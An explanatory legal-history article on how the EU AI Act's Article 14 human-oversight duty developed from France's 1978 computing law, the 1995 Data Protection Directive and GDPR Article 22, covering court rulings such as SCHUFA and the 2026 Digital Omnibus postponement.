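# From ethics principle to binding law: the history of the human oversight requirement

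## What the human oversight requirement is

Under European Union law, anyone who develops a high-risk AI system for the EU market must build it so that people can supervise it while it runs. This human oversight requirement is Article 14 of the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the EU's general law on AI. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but Article 14 does not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, it will apply to one group of high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to the rest from 2 August 2028.

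The idea is much older than the Act. French legislators wrote a related idea into a 1978 statute on computer files. Campaigners and diplomats later developed another for autonomous weapons, and the ethics codes of the late 2010s contained several more. These ideas are not all the same, and treating them as if they were causes a good deal of confusion about human control.

### What Article 14 requires

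*Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The developer can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both, and the measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and setting. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output correctly and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar. These requirements apply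 only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a developer can argue that a given system needs less. A stricter rule covers systems that identify people at a distance from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can lift that condition for police, migration, border and asylum work.

### Who owes the duty, and for which systems

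The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the Act's definitions of the two parties. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A *deployer* is a person or organisation that uses a system under its authority, except for private, non-professional use. So a firm that sells software for sorting job applications is a provider, and an employer that runs the software is a deployer. The applicants are neither, and Article 14 gives them no right to invoke, unlike the earlier data protection rules.

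A system can be *high-risk* in two ways under the classification rules in the European Commission's *Article 6*. Its use may be listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (National Law Review, 2026). Or it may form part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device or machinery. Classification depends on the use rather than the power of the technology, so even a fairly simple program that scores loan applicants can be high-risk. A *general-purpose AI model*, meaning one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many systems, is not high-risk in itself, however capable it is. A separate chapter of the Act deals with such models, and Article 14 does not cover them, as the legal newsletter In Principle notes in *Human oversight of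 AI systems*.

None of the 68 definitions in the 2024 Act covers human oversight. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) offer a workable definition, in which at least one natural person supervises a system, typically with the authority to influence its operation or its effects. They insist on this influence. Someone who can only observe can't prevent a risk from turning into harm, and someone whose stop button is broken, or whose objections everyone routinely ignores, is little better able to prevent it.

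*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, using it as a shortcut instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Article 14 mentions the bias by name, but requires only that the provider enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. The text does not require evidence that they resist it. Sterz and colleagues describe the research on human oversight as mixed.

### Four meanings of human control

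In law and policy, human control over a machine has meant that a person makes the decision, that a person can review or override the machine's decision, that a person can stop the system, or that people control what gets built and released.

France's 1978 law is a clear example of requiring a person to make the decision. Its final text appears in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977). If a court decision involved assessing someone's behaviour, the court could not base it on automated processing that profiled the person or their personality. The judge had to make that assessment, even if a program could do it better.

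Reviewing a decision is a weaker form of control than making it. If a person can only override the machine, its result stands when they do nothing, whereas a decision left to a person isn't made until they act. Sterz and colleagues imagine an AI tool that assesses university applications and makes recommendations to an admissions committee. They suggest that in this case it might be enough for the overseer to be able to overwrite or disregard the output and report problems to the provider.

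That would not help someone standing next to a factory robot as its arm swings the wrong way. For a robot that helps with assembly, the same researchers suggest a stop button or manual controls. Pressing a stop button is quick and does not require knowing what the right output would have been, but it also stops everything useful the system was doing. This type of control includes the *kill switch*, a built-in means of turning off a machine or AI system.

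Institutions usually control what gets built and released, and they do so away from the machine, often before anyone switches it on. Under the 1978 law, a French public body that wanted to process personal data by computer generally first needed a reasoned opinion from a new national commission, the CNIL. If the opinion was unfavourable, the body could go ahead only through a decree issued with the agreement of the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court. The AI Act also gives institutions this kind of control. National market surveillance authorities can order the withdrawal of a dangerous system that breaks the Act's rules. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, also describes powers under the Act to evaluate general-purpose models and require corrective measures from their providers.

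Article 14 is mainly about people being able to override or stop an AI system. Its two-person rule for biometric matches goes further by requiring people to make the decision themselves. Other parts of the Act cover control over a system's release.

A second set of terms partly overlaps with these meanings. It entered EU policy through the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which an expert group presented on 8 April 2019. With a *human in the loop*, as In Principle explains the term, the process cannot finish without a person's conscious involvement. A *human on the loop* monitors a process that runs by itself. A *human in command* supervises the system at a higher level and decides whether and when to use it. With software that sets pay rises, this person would check that the overall pattern is fair but leave individual rises alone. Many people use "human in the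 loop" for any arrangement that involves a person. In the strict sense, it comes close to a person taking the decision, and In Principle finds that the AI Act expressly requires it only for biometric identification.

The history of the requirement is largely one of shifts among the four meanings. It begins in France in 1974 with Philippe Boucher's article in *Le Monde*, "SAFARI ou la chasse aux Français" ("SAFARI, or the hunt for the French"), about a government project to link files on citizens. A decree of 8 November that year set up the Commission Informatique et libertés (1975) to study computing and civil liberties. The resulting rule concerned decisions about people. By 2017, when the European Parliament called for kill switches in robots, the focus had shifted to stopping the machine. The AI Act combines overriding and stopping, and since about 2023 legislators have turned to what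 the developers of the most capable models may build and release.

The 1978 law already gave people the right to contest the data and reasoning behind automated results used against them, so the history is not a neat progression from ethics principle to binding law. In exceptional circumstances, the CNIL could order the destruction of the storage media that held the data. This was a crude sort of off switch, controlled by the regulator rather than the operator.

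### Legal forms and how the EU makes law

The legal form of each of these texts determines whether it was binding. *Soft law* usually refers to guidelines, codes and resolutions that state a norm without legal force. The 2019 ethics guidelines are soft law, so a company did not break the law by ignoring them.

A *resolution* of the European Parliament, the EU's directly elected chamber, is also soft law. Article 288 of EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2012) lists regulations, directives, decisions, recommendations and opinions as the EU's legal acts (the last two without binding force), but not resolutions. Parliament can still ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a law. The Commission decides whether to act and must explain its decision, according to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*.

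A *directive* binds member states to a result but lets them choose the form and methods. They have to write it into national law, or "transpose" it, as EUR-Lex's *EU legal instruments* puts it. This can take years. The EU's data protection directive, 95/46/EC, dates from 24 October 1995, and in July 2001 the French government was still putting a bill to transpose it before the Assemblée nationale (2001).

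A *regulation* needs no such step because it applies directly in every member state. The AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 27 April 2016, which replaced the 1995 directive, are both regulations. National parliaments may still adjust their own statutes to fit, as the Assemblée nationale did for the GDPR in 2018.

The *articles* of a directive or regulation create the rights and duties. The *recitals* that precede them give reasons, and lawyers consult them when an article is unclear. In the AI Act, for example, Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but no article states outright that a deployer must have its system overseen. In Principle calls this an essential defect but argues, partly from recitals 66 and 73, that the duty still exists.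 The stronger part of its argument hardly needs the recitals, because the provider's instructions must describe the oversight measures, so a deployer who follows the instructions has to apply them. That reasoning does not cover cases where the provider fails to write the measures down. Recital 73 also mentions built-in constraints that a system cannot override, but Article 14 does not, and a recital alone cannot oblige a provider to install them.

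The Commission proposes a law to Parliament and to the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the member states. Both may amend the text over up to three readings, and the law passes once they agree on the same wording. Much of the negotiation happens in *trilogues*, informal meetings among representatives of the three institutions. More than 85 per cent of laws made this way pass at the first reading or early in the second.

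The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amendment that postponed Article 14, went through this process quickly. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, as part of a wider package described in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Council gave final approval on 29 June 2026. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026) notes how late the amendment was published, on 24 July, nine days before the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August. It entered into force on 27 July.

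A law can be in force well before all of it applies. The amended *Article 113 Entry into force and application* gives parts of the AI Act different starting dates. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, while the high-risk requirements start later. The French law was also delayed. It is dated 6 January 1978 but took full effect only on 1 January 1980, as CNIL's *1er rapport annuel 1978-1980* (1980) records.

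### Landmarks, 1974 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | *Le Monde* publishes Philippe Boucher's article on the SAFARI project |
| 8 November 1974 | A French decree sets up the Commission Informatique et libertés |
| 6 January 1978 | France enacts Law no. 78-17 on computing, files and liberties |
| 24 October 1995 | The EU adopts the Data Protection Directive (95/46/EC) |
| 2013 | The term "meaningful human control" enters the debate on autonomous weapons |
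| 27 April 2016 | The EU adopts the GDPR |
| February 2017 | The European Parliament adopts its resolution on robotics, with a call for kill switches |
| 8 April 2019 | The High-Level Expert Group on AI presents its ethics guidelines |
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models begin to apply |
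| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force and postpones Article 14 |

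## The rule on automated decisions in French law and the 1995 Directive

An *automated-decision rule* is a data protection rule that forbids or limits decisions about a person taken solely by automated processing. The idea goes back to Article 2 of France's 1978 law. That law grew out of the SAFARI affair, a scandal over who could link the state's files rather than over automated decisions, since almost nobody in France was yet letting computers make decisions about people.

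### SAFARI and the Tricot report

SAFARI stood for *Système automatisé pour les fichiers administratifs et le répertoire des individus*. INSEE, the national statistics institute, was building a computer file of the whole population's civil-status records, with the social security number as each person's single identifier. *Informatique & libertés* (Vitalis, 1976) explained that if every ministry adopted that number, officials could combine a person's school, military, medical, tax and employment records. INSEE had worked in secret, and *Le Monde* made a hunting joke about the acronym in a March 1974 headline. The government renamed the system. The prime minister barred departments from linking any more files without his permission, and told the minister of justice to set up a commission.

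The Commission Informatique et libertés, chaired by Bernard Chenot, produced its report in June 1975. It is usually called the Tricot report, after the general rapporteur, Bernard Tricot. The commission looked for people whose freedoms computers had harmed and found few. Private agencies were offering to tell employers which workers to distrust, but they still kept their files by hand. People could hardly ever find out or dispute what a computer held about them, though the same was true of many paper files. The commission still wanted to act, because most safeguards would take years to have an effect and the number of computers in French public administration had more than doubled between 1970 and 1974. It openly acknowledged that the French case for legislating was based on a forecast.

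The commission's forecast also covered the computer's reputation for never being wrong. A programmer could make a computer catch contradictions in the data, the commission wrote, but the computer would carry out biased or legally dubious reasoning with no "capacity for astonishment". Its results would still seem authoritative, and the people who used them would usually have an interest in invoking that authority. The commission accepted that officials could use computers to prepare decisions, provided they exercised their own judgement before making them. It considered relying entirely on a computer to assess human situations an abdication (*démission*), but made an exception for decisions that were bound to be automatic in any case.

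The commission's last chapter dealt with people's ability to dispute the "truths" that come out of computers. It wanted organisations to keep their data accessible, so that others could check whether a result rested on false or incomplete information, and to keep a record of the processing. Computing professionals objected that programs were too numerous and changed too often to keep such a record. The commission accepted the difficulty but thought it unacceptable to lose the record where the results had appreciable consequences for individuals or groups. It thought people should be able to challenge the processing immediately unless there was a legitimate reason to prevent it.

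The commission's sharpest warning was about mathematical models. French officials had begun to use "systems analysis", in which specialists model, say, a city's transport or a river basin and calculate where each option would lead. The commission thought the method valuable because it forces people to analyse a problem precisely. But specialists can leave out important variables, or give an exact mathematical form to causes that nobody understands well, and the commission thought that in practice people tend to forget these objections. The modellers know a great deal about the subject and soon seem more competent than anyone else, while the official in charge usually can't check how the model works and has only common sense to challenge it with. The commission called this danger "substitution de pouvoir" (substitution of power), because the modellers come to play a major part in a decision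 that formally belongs to someone else. If they have also biased the program towards one option without the official knowing, this can become an abuse of power.

This fear resembles what researchers now call automation bias. It differs from the fear of a machine deciding alone, because an official still signs the decision. But automation bias covers only the person who relies on the output, and the commission also worried about the people who produce it. Its remedies were mostly about disclosure. Modellers would have to reveal the nature and source of their data and the reasoning behind their programs. Officials would have to declare when they had relied on a model for a decision affecting civil liberties, and be ready to answer questions from experts chosen by a new supervisory body. The commission admitted that it had no French precedent to follow.

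The report got little public reaction. Vitalis admired its breadth, because the laws other countries had passed since 1970 protected only private life, whereas the commission had also considered workers, unions, businesses and the balance of power within the state. But he thought it had stopped halfway, because people needed to be able to put forward their own data as well as check other people's.

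### Article 2 of the 1978 law

Article 2 of bill no. 2516, which the government introduced on 9 August 1976, prohibited fully automated decisions by courts and public administrations, according to Djeffal (2020) in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*. Parliament extended the prohibition to private bodies and made the rule for courts stricter. The Sénat amended the version it received from the Assemblée nationale and passed its own text at first reading on 17 November 1977. That text, *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique et aux libertés* (1977), already contains the final wording of the article, which did not change again although the two chambers continued to disagree about other provisions.

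In the final text that the Sénat adopted on 21 December 1977, the first paragraph of Article 2 bars courts from using an automated profile as a basis (*fondement*) for judging behaviour. The second paragraph bars administrations and private bodies only from using one as the *sole* basis (*seul fondement*) for the same kind of judgment, so Article 2 still lets them use a profile alongside other grounds.

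Suppose a program scores people's reliability from their past debts, jobs and contact with the police. A judge deciding whether to release a man with a poor score until his trial may not rely on the score at all, even as one factor among many. If the man then asks a bank for a loan, the bank may consider the score as long as its decision also has some other basis, such as an employee's own assessment of his circumstances. The bank breaks the law if it automatically refuses everyone below a certain score. The same rule applies to a town hall allocating flats. Article 3 also gives the man the right to contest automated results.

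Article 2 leaves out a good deal. Calculating someone's wages involves no judgement of their behaviour, so a computer may do it alone, which fits the Tricot report's view that payroll files posed no real threat to freedom. The article also leaves out decisions about groups, which fits the commission's concerns less well. The commission worried, for example, about the freedom of people living in a valley that computers had picked as the best site for a dangerous factory. Article 2 does not protect them, because nobody has profiled them. The planning models that prompted the warning about a substitution of power mostly fall outside the article for the same reason.

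Djeffal takes the legislators' reasons from the 1977 report that Senator Jacques Thyraud wrote for the Sénat's law committee. The French had looked abroad, particularly at "crime coefficients" in the United States. They feared that decisions would lose their "humane character", though they conceded that human decisions could be "fallible" too. They also feared a general "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", especially when a decision required interpreting the law. Djeffal points out that for the French this was still a distant scenario. Decades later, software that predicts reoffending for US courts became an early focus of the modern debate about algorithms.

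If officials are inclined to hide behind the computer, the rule for administrations and private bodies looks rather weak. An official who has already accepted the machine's answer can quickly add another reason to the file. Keeping the profile out of the decision altogether is a much better safeguard, but Parliament required that only of courts. The legislators had admitted that people are fallible, and they seem to have accepted that judges would sometimes make worse decisions without the profile.

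### How the European drafts changed the rule

For more than a decade, hardly any other country adopted a rule like France's. The early German data protection laws had none, and neither did the Council of Europe's Convention 108 of 1981, the first international treaty on data protection. According to Bygrave's *Minding the machine* (2000), only a few countries had such a rule before the 1995 Directive, among them France, Portugal (1991) and Spain (1992).

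When the European Commission proposed a data protection directive in September 1990, it adopted the French paragraph on administrations and private bodies almost word for word but left out the stricter rule for courts. It also changed the form of the rule by granting each person a right "not to be subject to" such a decision, in the wording that Bygrave quotes. Djeffal nevertheless describes this draft, which had no exceptions, as a general prohibition. Under a right, a bank may be able to continue making such decisions until a customer complains, whereas a prohibition would bind it regardless.

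The Commission explained the rule in terms of power. When large institutions hold extensive profiles of people and decide solely on the basis of someone's "data shadow", it wrote, this "deprives the individual of the capacity to influence decision-making processes within those institutions". (Djeffal places the passage in a second draft, but Bygrave gives a page number in the 1990 document.) On this view, the harm is that the person has no part in the decision, which can happen even if the profile is accurate.

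The European Parliament accepted that some automated decisions might be necessary and added exceptions. In return, it wanted people to be able to see and challenge the information and arguments behind a result that went against them, much like Article 3 of the French law. The Commission's amended proposal of October 1992 then narrowed the right to decisions "adversely affecting" a person and based solely on automatic processing that defined a "personality profile".

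The Commission's notes to the 1992 draft, which Bygrave reproduces, give examples of what the rule would forbid and allow. An employer could not reject a job applicant solely because of a computerised psychological test, or rank applicants by their scores on one. A cash machine could refuse to pay out to someone over their credit limit, because that involved no profile of their personality. A company could send a brochure to people selected by a computer, because this did not affect them adversely. The Commission suggested that a lender could approve a loan on an automatic score alone, but after a poor score had to protect the applicant's interests, for example by delaying its answer until it had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case.

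The same notes contain a passage very close to one in the Tricot report of seventeen years earlier. The Commission warned that because results from increasingly sophisticated software seem objective and beyond dispute, "a human decision-maker may attach too much weight" to them, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities". As Djeffal notes, the Commission still treated this as a future danger, saying it might become a major problem "in future".

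The member states reportedly disagreed in the Council about whether to have a rule at all. The version they settled on sets out a right, followed by exceptions. Article 15(1) of the Directive requires member states to give every person the right not to be subject to certain decisions. The right covers decisions that produce legal effects for the person or significantly affect them, and that are based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. This version no longer contains the words "adversely" and "personality profile".

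Article 15(2) also required member states to allow such decisions in two situations. The first was when the decision was part of entering into or carrying out a contract, and either the person got what they asked for or suitable measures protected their interests, such as a chance to put their point of view. The second was when a law authorised the decision and laid down safeguards. A separate article required exceptions for journalism and for artistic and literary expression, but Bygrave thought these would rarely matter for automated decisions.

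Bygrave criticizes the assumption that someone who gets the contract they asked for has nothing to complain about. He imagines a bank's automated service that offers a customer a loan but ignores details that would have earned them a larger one on better terms. The customer may be satisfied, because nothing reveals the mistake. A job applicant who is hired because of a psychometric test might still find the test demeaning, or might have qualified for a better job that the test failed to identify. The "flesh and blood" study of 1992 would not have helped either of them, since it was only for people with poor scores.

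National legislators could still turn the right back into a prohibition. Belgium did so in 1998, while Norway, outside the EU, left it to each person to object. The Italian jurist Stefano Rodotà had already criticised such reliance on the individual at an OECD seminar in 1974, in remarks that Vitalis quotes. He argued that the imbalance between an isolated person and the large organisations that collect data made talk of individual control illusory, and that a government could use such control as an alibi. Rodotà was talking about control over personal files in general, but his objection fits Article 15 well, because people can object to an automated decision only if they know it was made.

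### Bygrave's four conditions

Bygrave's article is a close reading of Article 15(1), which he considered one of the Directive's most innovative provisions and one of the hardest to construe. He divides it into four conditions, all of which must hold before anyone can use the right:

1. Someone makes a decision about a person.
2. The decision has legal or otherwise significant effects on that person.
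3. It is based solely on automated data processing.
4. The data are meant to evaluate certain personal aspects of the person.

He reads "decision" broadly. An organisation can't avoid the rule by calling the result advice if whoever makes the decision is likely to act on it. He even counts it as a decision when a website's software changes an advertisement to suit a visitor's browsing history. If a decision requires a human mind, he thinks the programmer's is enough.

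The effects need not be financial. Bygrave suggests that the insult to a person's dignity of being judged by a machine might sometimes be significant in itself, although the person's own feelings don't decide whether it is. He doubts that the right covers purely beneficial decisions, even though the provision doesn't include the word "adversely". Most advertising is too trivial to count, but charging some visitors to a website more than others could qualify. So could a job test after which no applicant is hired, even though nothing in their lives has changed.

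The word "solely" causes the most trouble. Read strictly, it would make the article useless, because people write the programs and so no decision is wholly automatic. Bygrave therefore proposes a relative meaning, under which a decision is solely automated if no person actively exercises real influence on its outcome. If an employee signs whatever the software produces without assessing it, the decision still counts as solely automated. This partly addresses the fear of abdication, because a signature alone won't take a decision outside the rule. But it doesn't cover an employee who examines the result and gives it far too much weight, which is the case the Commission had described in 1992. The test is also hard to apply from outside, since a customer can't tell how much thought went into a refusal.

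The personal aspects must concern someone's character, meaning their abilities, behaviour, preferences or needs. A blood type or reaction time doesn't count by itself. The article doesn't apply when a bank's computer refuses cash because an account is empty, but it does apply when the refusal rests on an automated analysis of the customer's payment history. Bygrave gives the borderline case of a computer that decides pension eligibility purely from a person's income and assets. According to an official Norwegian report of 1997, the rule did not cover this, but Bygrave sees solid grounds for thinking it does.

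On Bygrave's reading, when someone meets all four conditions and objects successfully, the organisation only has to review critically the criteria behind the decision, not change them or add others. Article 12(a) of the Directive probably had more practical force. It entitled people to know the logic involved in such decisions, so in effect organisations had to understand and document their own systems. The Tricot commission had wanted something similar when it asked for records of processing.

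Bygrave compared the right to a house of cards, because it applies only if every condition is met. He thought it "quite easy to topple" given the data processing practices of 2000. He still wanted legislators to treat the underlying principle as a core part of data protection, and he expected it to matter more as automated profiling spread.

The evidence that people made little use of the rule is mostly indirect. Bygrave wrote in 2000 that fully automated decisions of the kind the rule covered still seemed far from widespread, and he found little authoritative guidance on what Article 15 meant. He cites no judgment applying it, though the national laws implementing the Directive were very new. He also expected it to make less difference in the public sector, at least where administrative law already gave people broad rights of appeal. The principle had limited success abroad. The International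 Labour Office included it in a 1997 code of practice on workers' data. But the EU left it out of the 2000 "safe harbor" agreement on data transfers to the United States, against the advice of its own data protection working party, and bills then before the Canadian and Australian parliaments made no specific provision for it. This is reasonable evidence that the rule had few occasions for use around 2000, but it is little guide to the years up to 2018, when Article 22 of the GDPR replaced Article 15.

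France kept its separate treatment of courts. In April 2018, while deputies were adapting the 1978 law to the GDPR, a committee of the Assemblée nationale adopted an amendment from its rapporteur, Paula Forteza. *Amendement n° CL104* (Forteza, 2018) bars courts from basing any assessment of a person's behaviour on automated processing meant to evaluate their personality. For other decisions with legal or significant effects, it bars such processing only as the sole basis.

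## What the GDPR passed on to AI law

Article 22 of the GDPR succeeded the 1995 rule on automated decisions. When the European Commission began planning a law on AI, it was one of the few existing rules that dealt at all directly with AI systems, as Djeffal observed in 2020. Article 22 is therefore an obvious place to look for the origins of Article 14 of the AI Act, though the two are less alike than they first appear.

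### The drafting of Article 22

The Commission's 2012 draft stayed fairly close to the Directive. It would have given people a right not to be subject to a measure with legal or significant effects if it was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate or predict things such as their work, health or behaviour. But the draft allowed such measures if the person consented, an exception the Commission had ruled out when it drafted the Directive. The draft also mentioned a "right to obtain human intervention" as a possible safeguard. The Directive's example had been a chance to put one's point of view, which did not guarantee that a person would consider it.

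The European Parliament wanted much stricter rules. Its 2014 text gave everyone the right to object to profiling, and it prohibited profiling with serious effects from being based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. A person had to assess each case and explain the resulting decision. Djeffal calls this stricter than the French law of 1978, which is true except for that law's rule for courts.

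The Council, Parliament and Commission settled on the final wording of Article 22 of the GDPR in trilogue. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

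Parliament's version of the GDPR would have required a bank employee to assess a loan application before the bank could refuse it. Under the final version, the bank can refuse automatically if one of the exceptions applies, and an employee looks at the case only if the applicant asks.

The compromise extended the old rule in some ways. The new rule no longer requires that the data be meant to evaluate someone's personal aspects, so on a plain reading it covers a computer that decides pension eligibility from income and assets alone, though some German commentators still read the old condition into it. The safeguards for contracts also apply when people get the contract they asked for. This only partly addresses Bygrave's complaint about the customer who unknowingly accepts a worse loan, because the customer still has to suspect that something is wrong.

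### Human involvement that counts

A company can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision, so the article's reach depends on how much that person must do. According to Djeffal, commentators disagree on this. Some look at the reviewer's qualifications and competence, and others at whether the reviewer actually influenced the outcome. Opposing commentators stress that the human is solely accountable even if their involvement was a formality.

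In guidelines revised in February 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement. Oversight has to be meaningful. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Like Bygrave, the authorities did not count an employee's routine approval as real influence. They set a similar standard for anyone who reviews a decision afterwards at the affected person's request.

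The guidelines are soft law, and the test is hard to apply. An organisation can use job descriptions to show that a reviewer has authority, but showing real influence requires records of what reviewers did. Even these records can mislead, since a reviewer who changes one decision in a thousand may be checking an excellent system or may have stopped reading. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a dispute over human review, brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their limited involvement was little more than a symbolic act.

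### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, then had to decide who makes an automated decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies businesses with scores for how likely people are to meet their payment obligations. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, identified in the judgment as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency for the data behind the score and for the deletion of anything incorrect. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the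 Court of Justice.

In its judgment of 7 December 2023 (C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the EU held that calculating a person's credit score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person.

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA produced the score by profiling, which is automated processing. The effects were significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low. The Court was also concerned that protection would have a gap if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. Article 22 would then not bind the agency, and the applicant would have to seek an explanation from the bank, which generally does not know how the agency reached the score.

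The judgment also went a long way towards settling the old question of whether Article 22 is a prohibition or only a right. The Court treated it as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone objects. An agency in SCHUFA's position therefore needs one of the exceptions before it calculates such a score. The Court had serious doubts about the German provision that might provide one, and left the Wiesbaden court to examine it.

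A credit score still falls under Article 22 if a bank employee formally approves or refuses the loan but relies heavily on the score. Bygrave had argued in 2000 that organisations should not be able to avoid the rule by calling a result advice, and the Court extended much the same idea to two separate companies. Its test is also fairly close to the word "predominantly", which Parliament failed to get into the GDPR. But the Court did not say how strong the reliance must be. A lender that turns down nearly everyone with a low score is an easy case, but it is much harder to classify one that weighs the score against a long interview and a business plan.

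The Court returned to credit scoring on 27 February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough. The Court linked this right to Article 22, because people can't usefully contest a decision they don't understand. If the credit agency claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

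### The proposal to reword Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's data laws that is separate from the one that postponed Article 14. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's new wording for Article 22. The new wording would no longer refer to a right and would allow a decision based solely on automated processing "only where" one of the same three grounds applies. It would also treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

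The second change matters more. Under the 2018 guidelines, automation is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists, although a company facing tens of thousands of job applications may need software to make a shortlist. A bank can nearly always have an employee decide on a loan, so on a strict reading it could rarely show that automation is necessary. Under the Commission's wording, the option of using an employee would no longer rule out automation, and the bank would only have to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.

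AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission is moving away from a general ban on solely automated decisions. Read literally, the words "only where" still forbid such decisions outside the three grounds. The ban would therefore formally remain, but with a much wider exception for contracts.

The member states resisted the change to the structure of Article 22. In March 2026, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed signs that the Council was dropping it. An explanatory note of 17 April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that the compromise text kept both the prohibition and the right. The text retained the Commission's idea about contracts as a clarification in a recital, to guide the interpretation of the word "necessary". The presidency's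 list of GDPR simplifications of 11 June, in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), included none to Article 22.

Some critics wanted the reform to go further. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objects that the package left enforcement unchanged, so the authorities that had interpreted the GDPR broadly would interpret any new exemptions narrowly. That prediction seems fair for a clarification that appears only in a recital.

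The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Trilogues cannot begin before then (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), and Article 22 keeps its 2016 wording in the meantime.

### What reached the AI Act

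The 2018 GDPR guidelines and the AI Act overlap most clearly in how they describe the human overseer. The guidelines call for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. Article 26 of the AI Act uses nearly the same wording, requiring overseers to have "competence, training and authority". But the GDPR places these responsibilities on the one organisation responsible for the decision, while the Act splits them between two parties. Under Article 26, an employer must choose a capable overseer and give them authority, and under Article 14, the software company must make sure the overseer can actually change the result.

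The AI Act adds training and awareness of automation bias. It leaves out the duty to consider all the relevant data, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires the overseer to have any actual influence. Suppose a company's well-trained overseers accept every recommendation for a year. Under the GDPR, this would be some evidence that the decisions were solely automated. Under Article 26, the company could argue that it had complied because the overseers had been free to disagree.

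Article 14 of the AI Act creates no individual right, so a job applicant rejected with the help of high-risk software cannot use the article to demand that a person reconsider. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them, and they keep their GDPR rights. But if an employee took a real part in the rejection, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, and neither law gives the applicant a right to a second human opinion.

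Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply when a recruiter reads every application and uses the software's ranking as one consideration. Article 14 of the AI Act still applies to the same software, because it covers high-risk systems however much the recruiter does. A company can therefore avoid the GDPR rule by involving a person in the decision, but it needs human oversight to comply with the AI Act.

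Article 22 also concerns one decision about one person, whereas Article 14 covers a system for as long as it is in use. An overseer who watches a recruitment system over several months might notice that it keeps rejecting people with foreign qualifications, which a reviewer who sees only one complaint would probably miss. Article 14 also covers systems that make no decisions about individuals, such as software controlling a water supply.

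### Data protection or product safety

Djeffal offers the best argument for treating Article 22 as the ancestor of Article 14. Article 22 requires "suitable measures" to protect people's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests, and the measures it lists are only a minimum. Djeffal reads this as a duty to build legal values into a system's design from the start, which would make Article 22 a design rule much like Article 14. He gives the example of software that selects tax returns for fraud checks. Explaining its choices could help cheats avoid detection, so independent oversight might protect taxpayers better.

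But Djeffal presents this as a potential that others had largely overlooked, so it is weak evidence of what the drafters of the AI Act had in mind. He also notes that the requirements in the Commission's 2020 white paper on AI, including human oversight, were all measures that Article 22 could demand. He attributes this to how few useful measures Article 22 excludes, so the same would be true of almost any safeguard.

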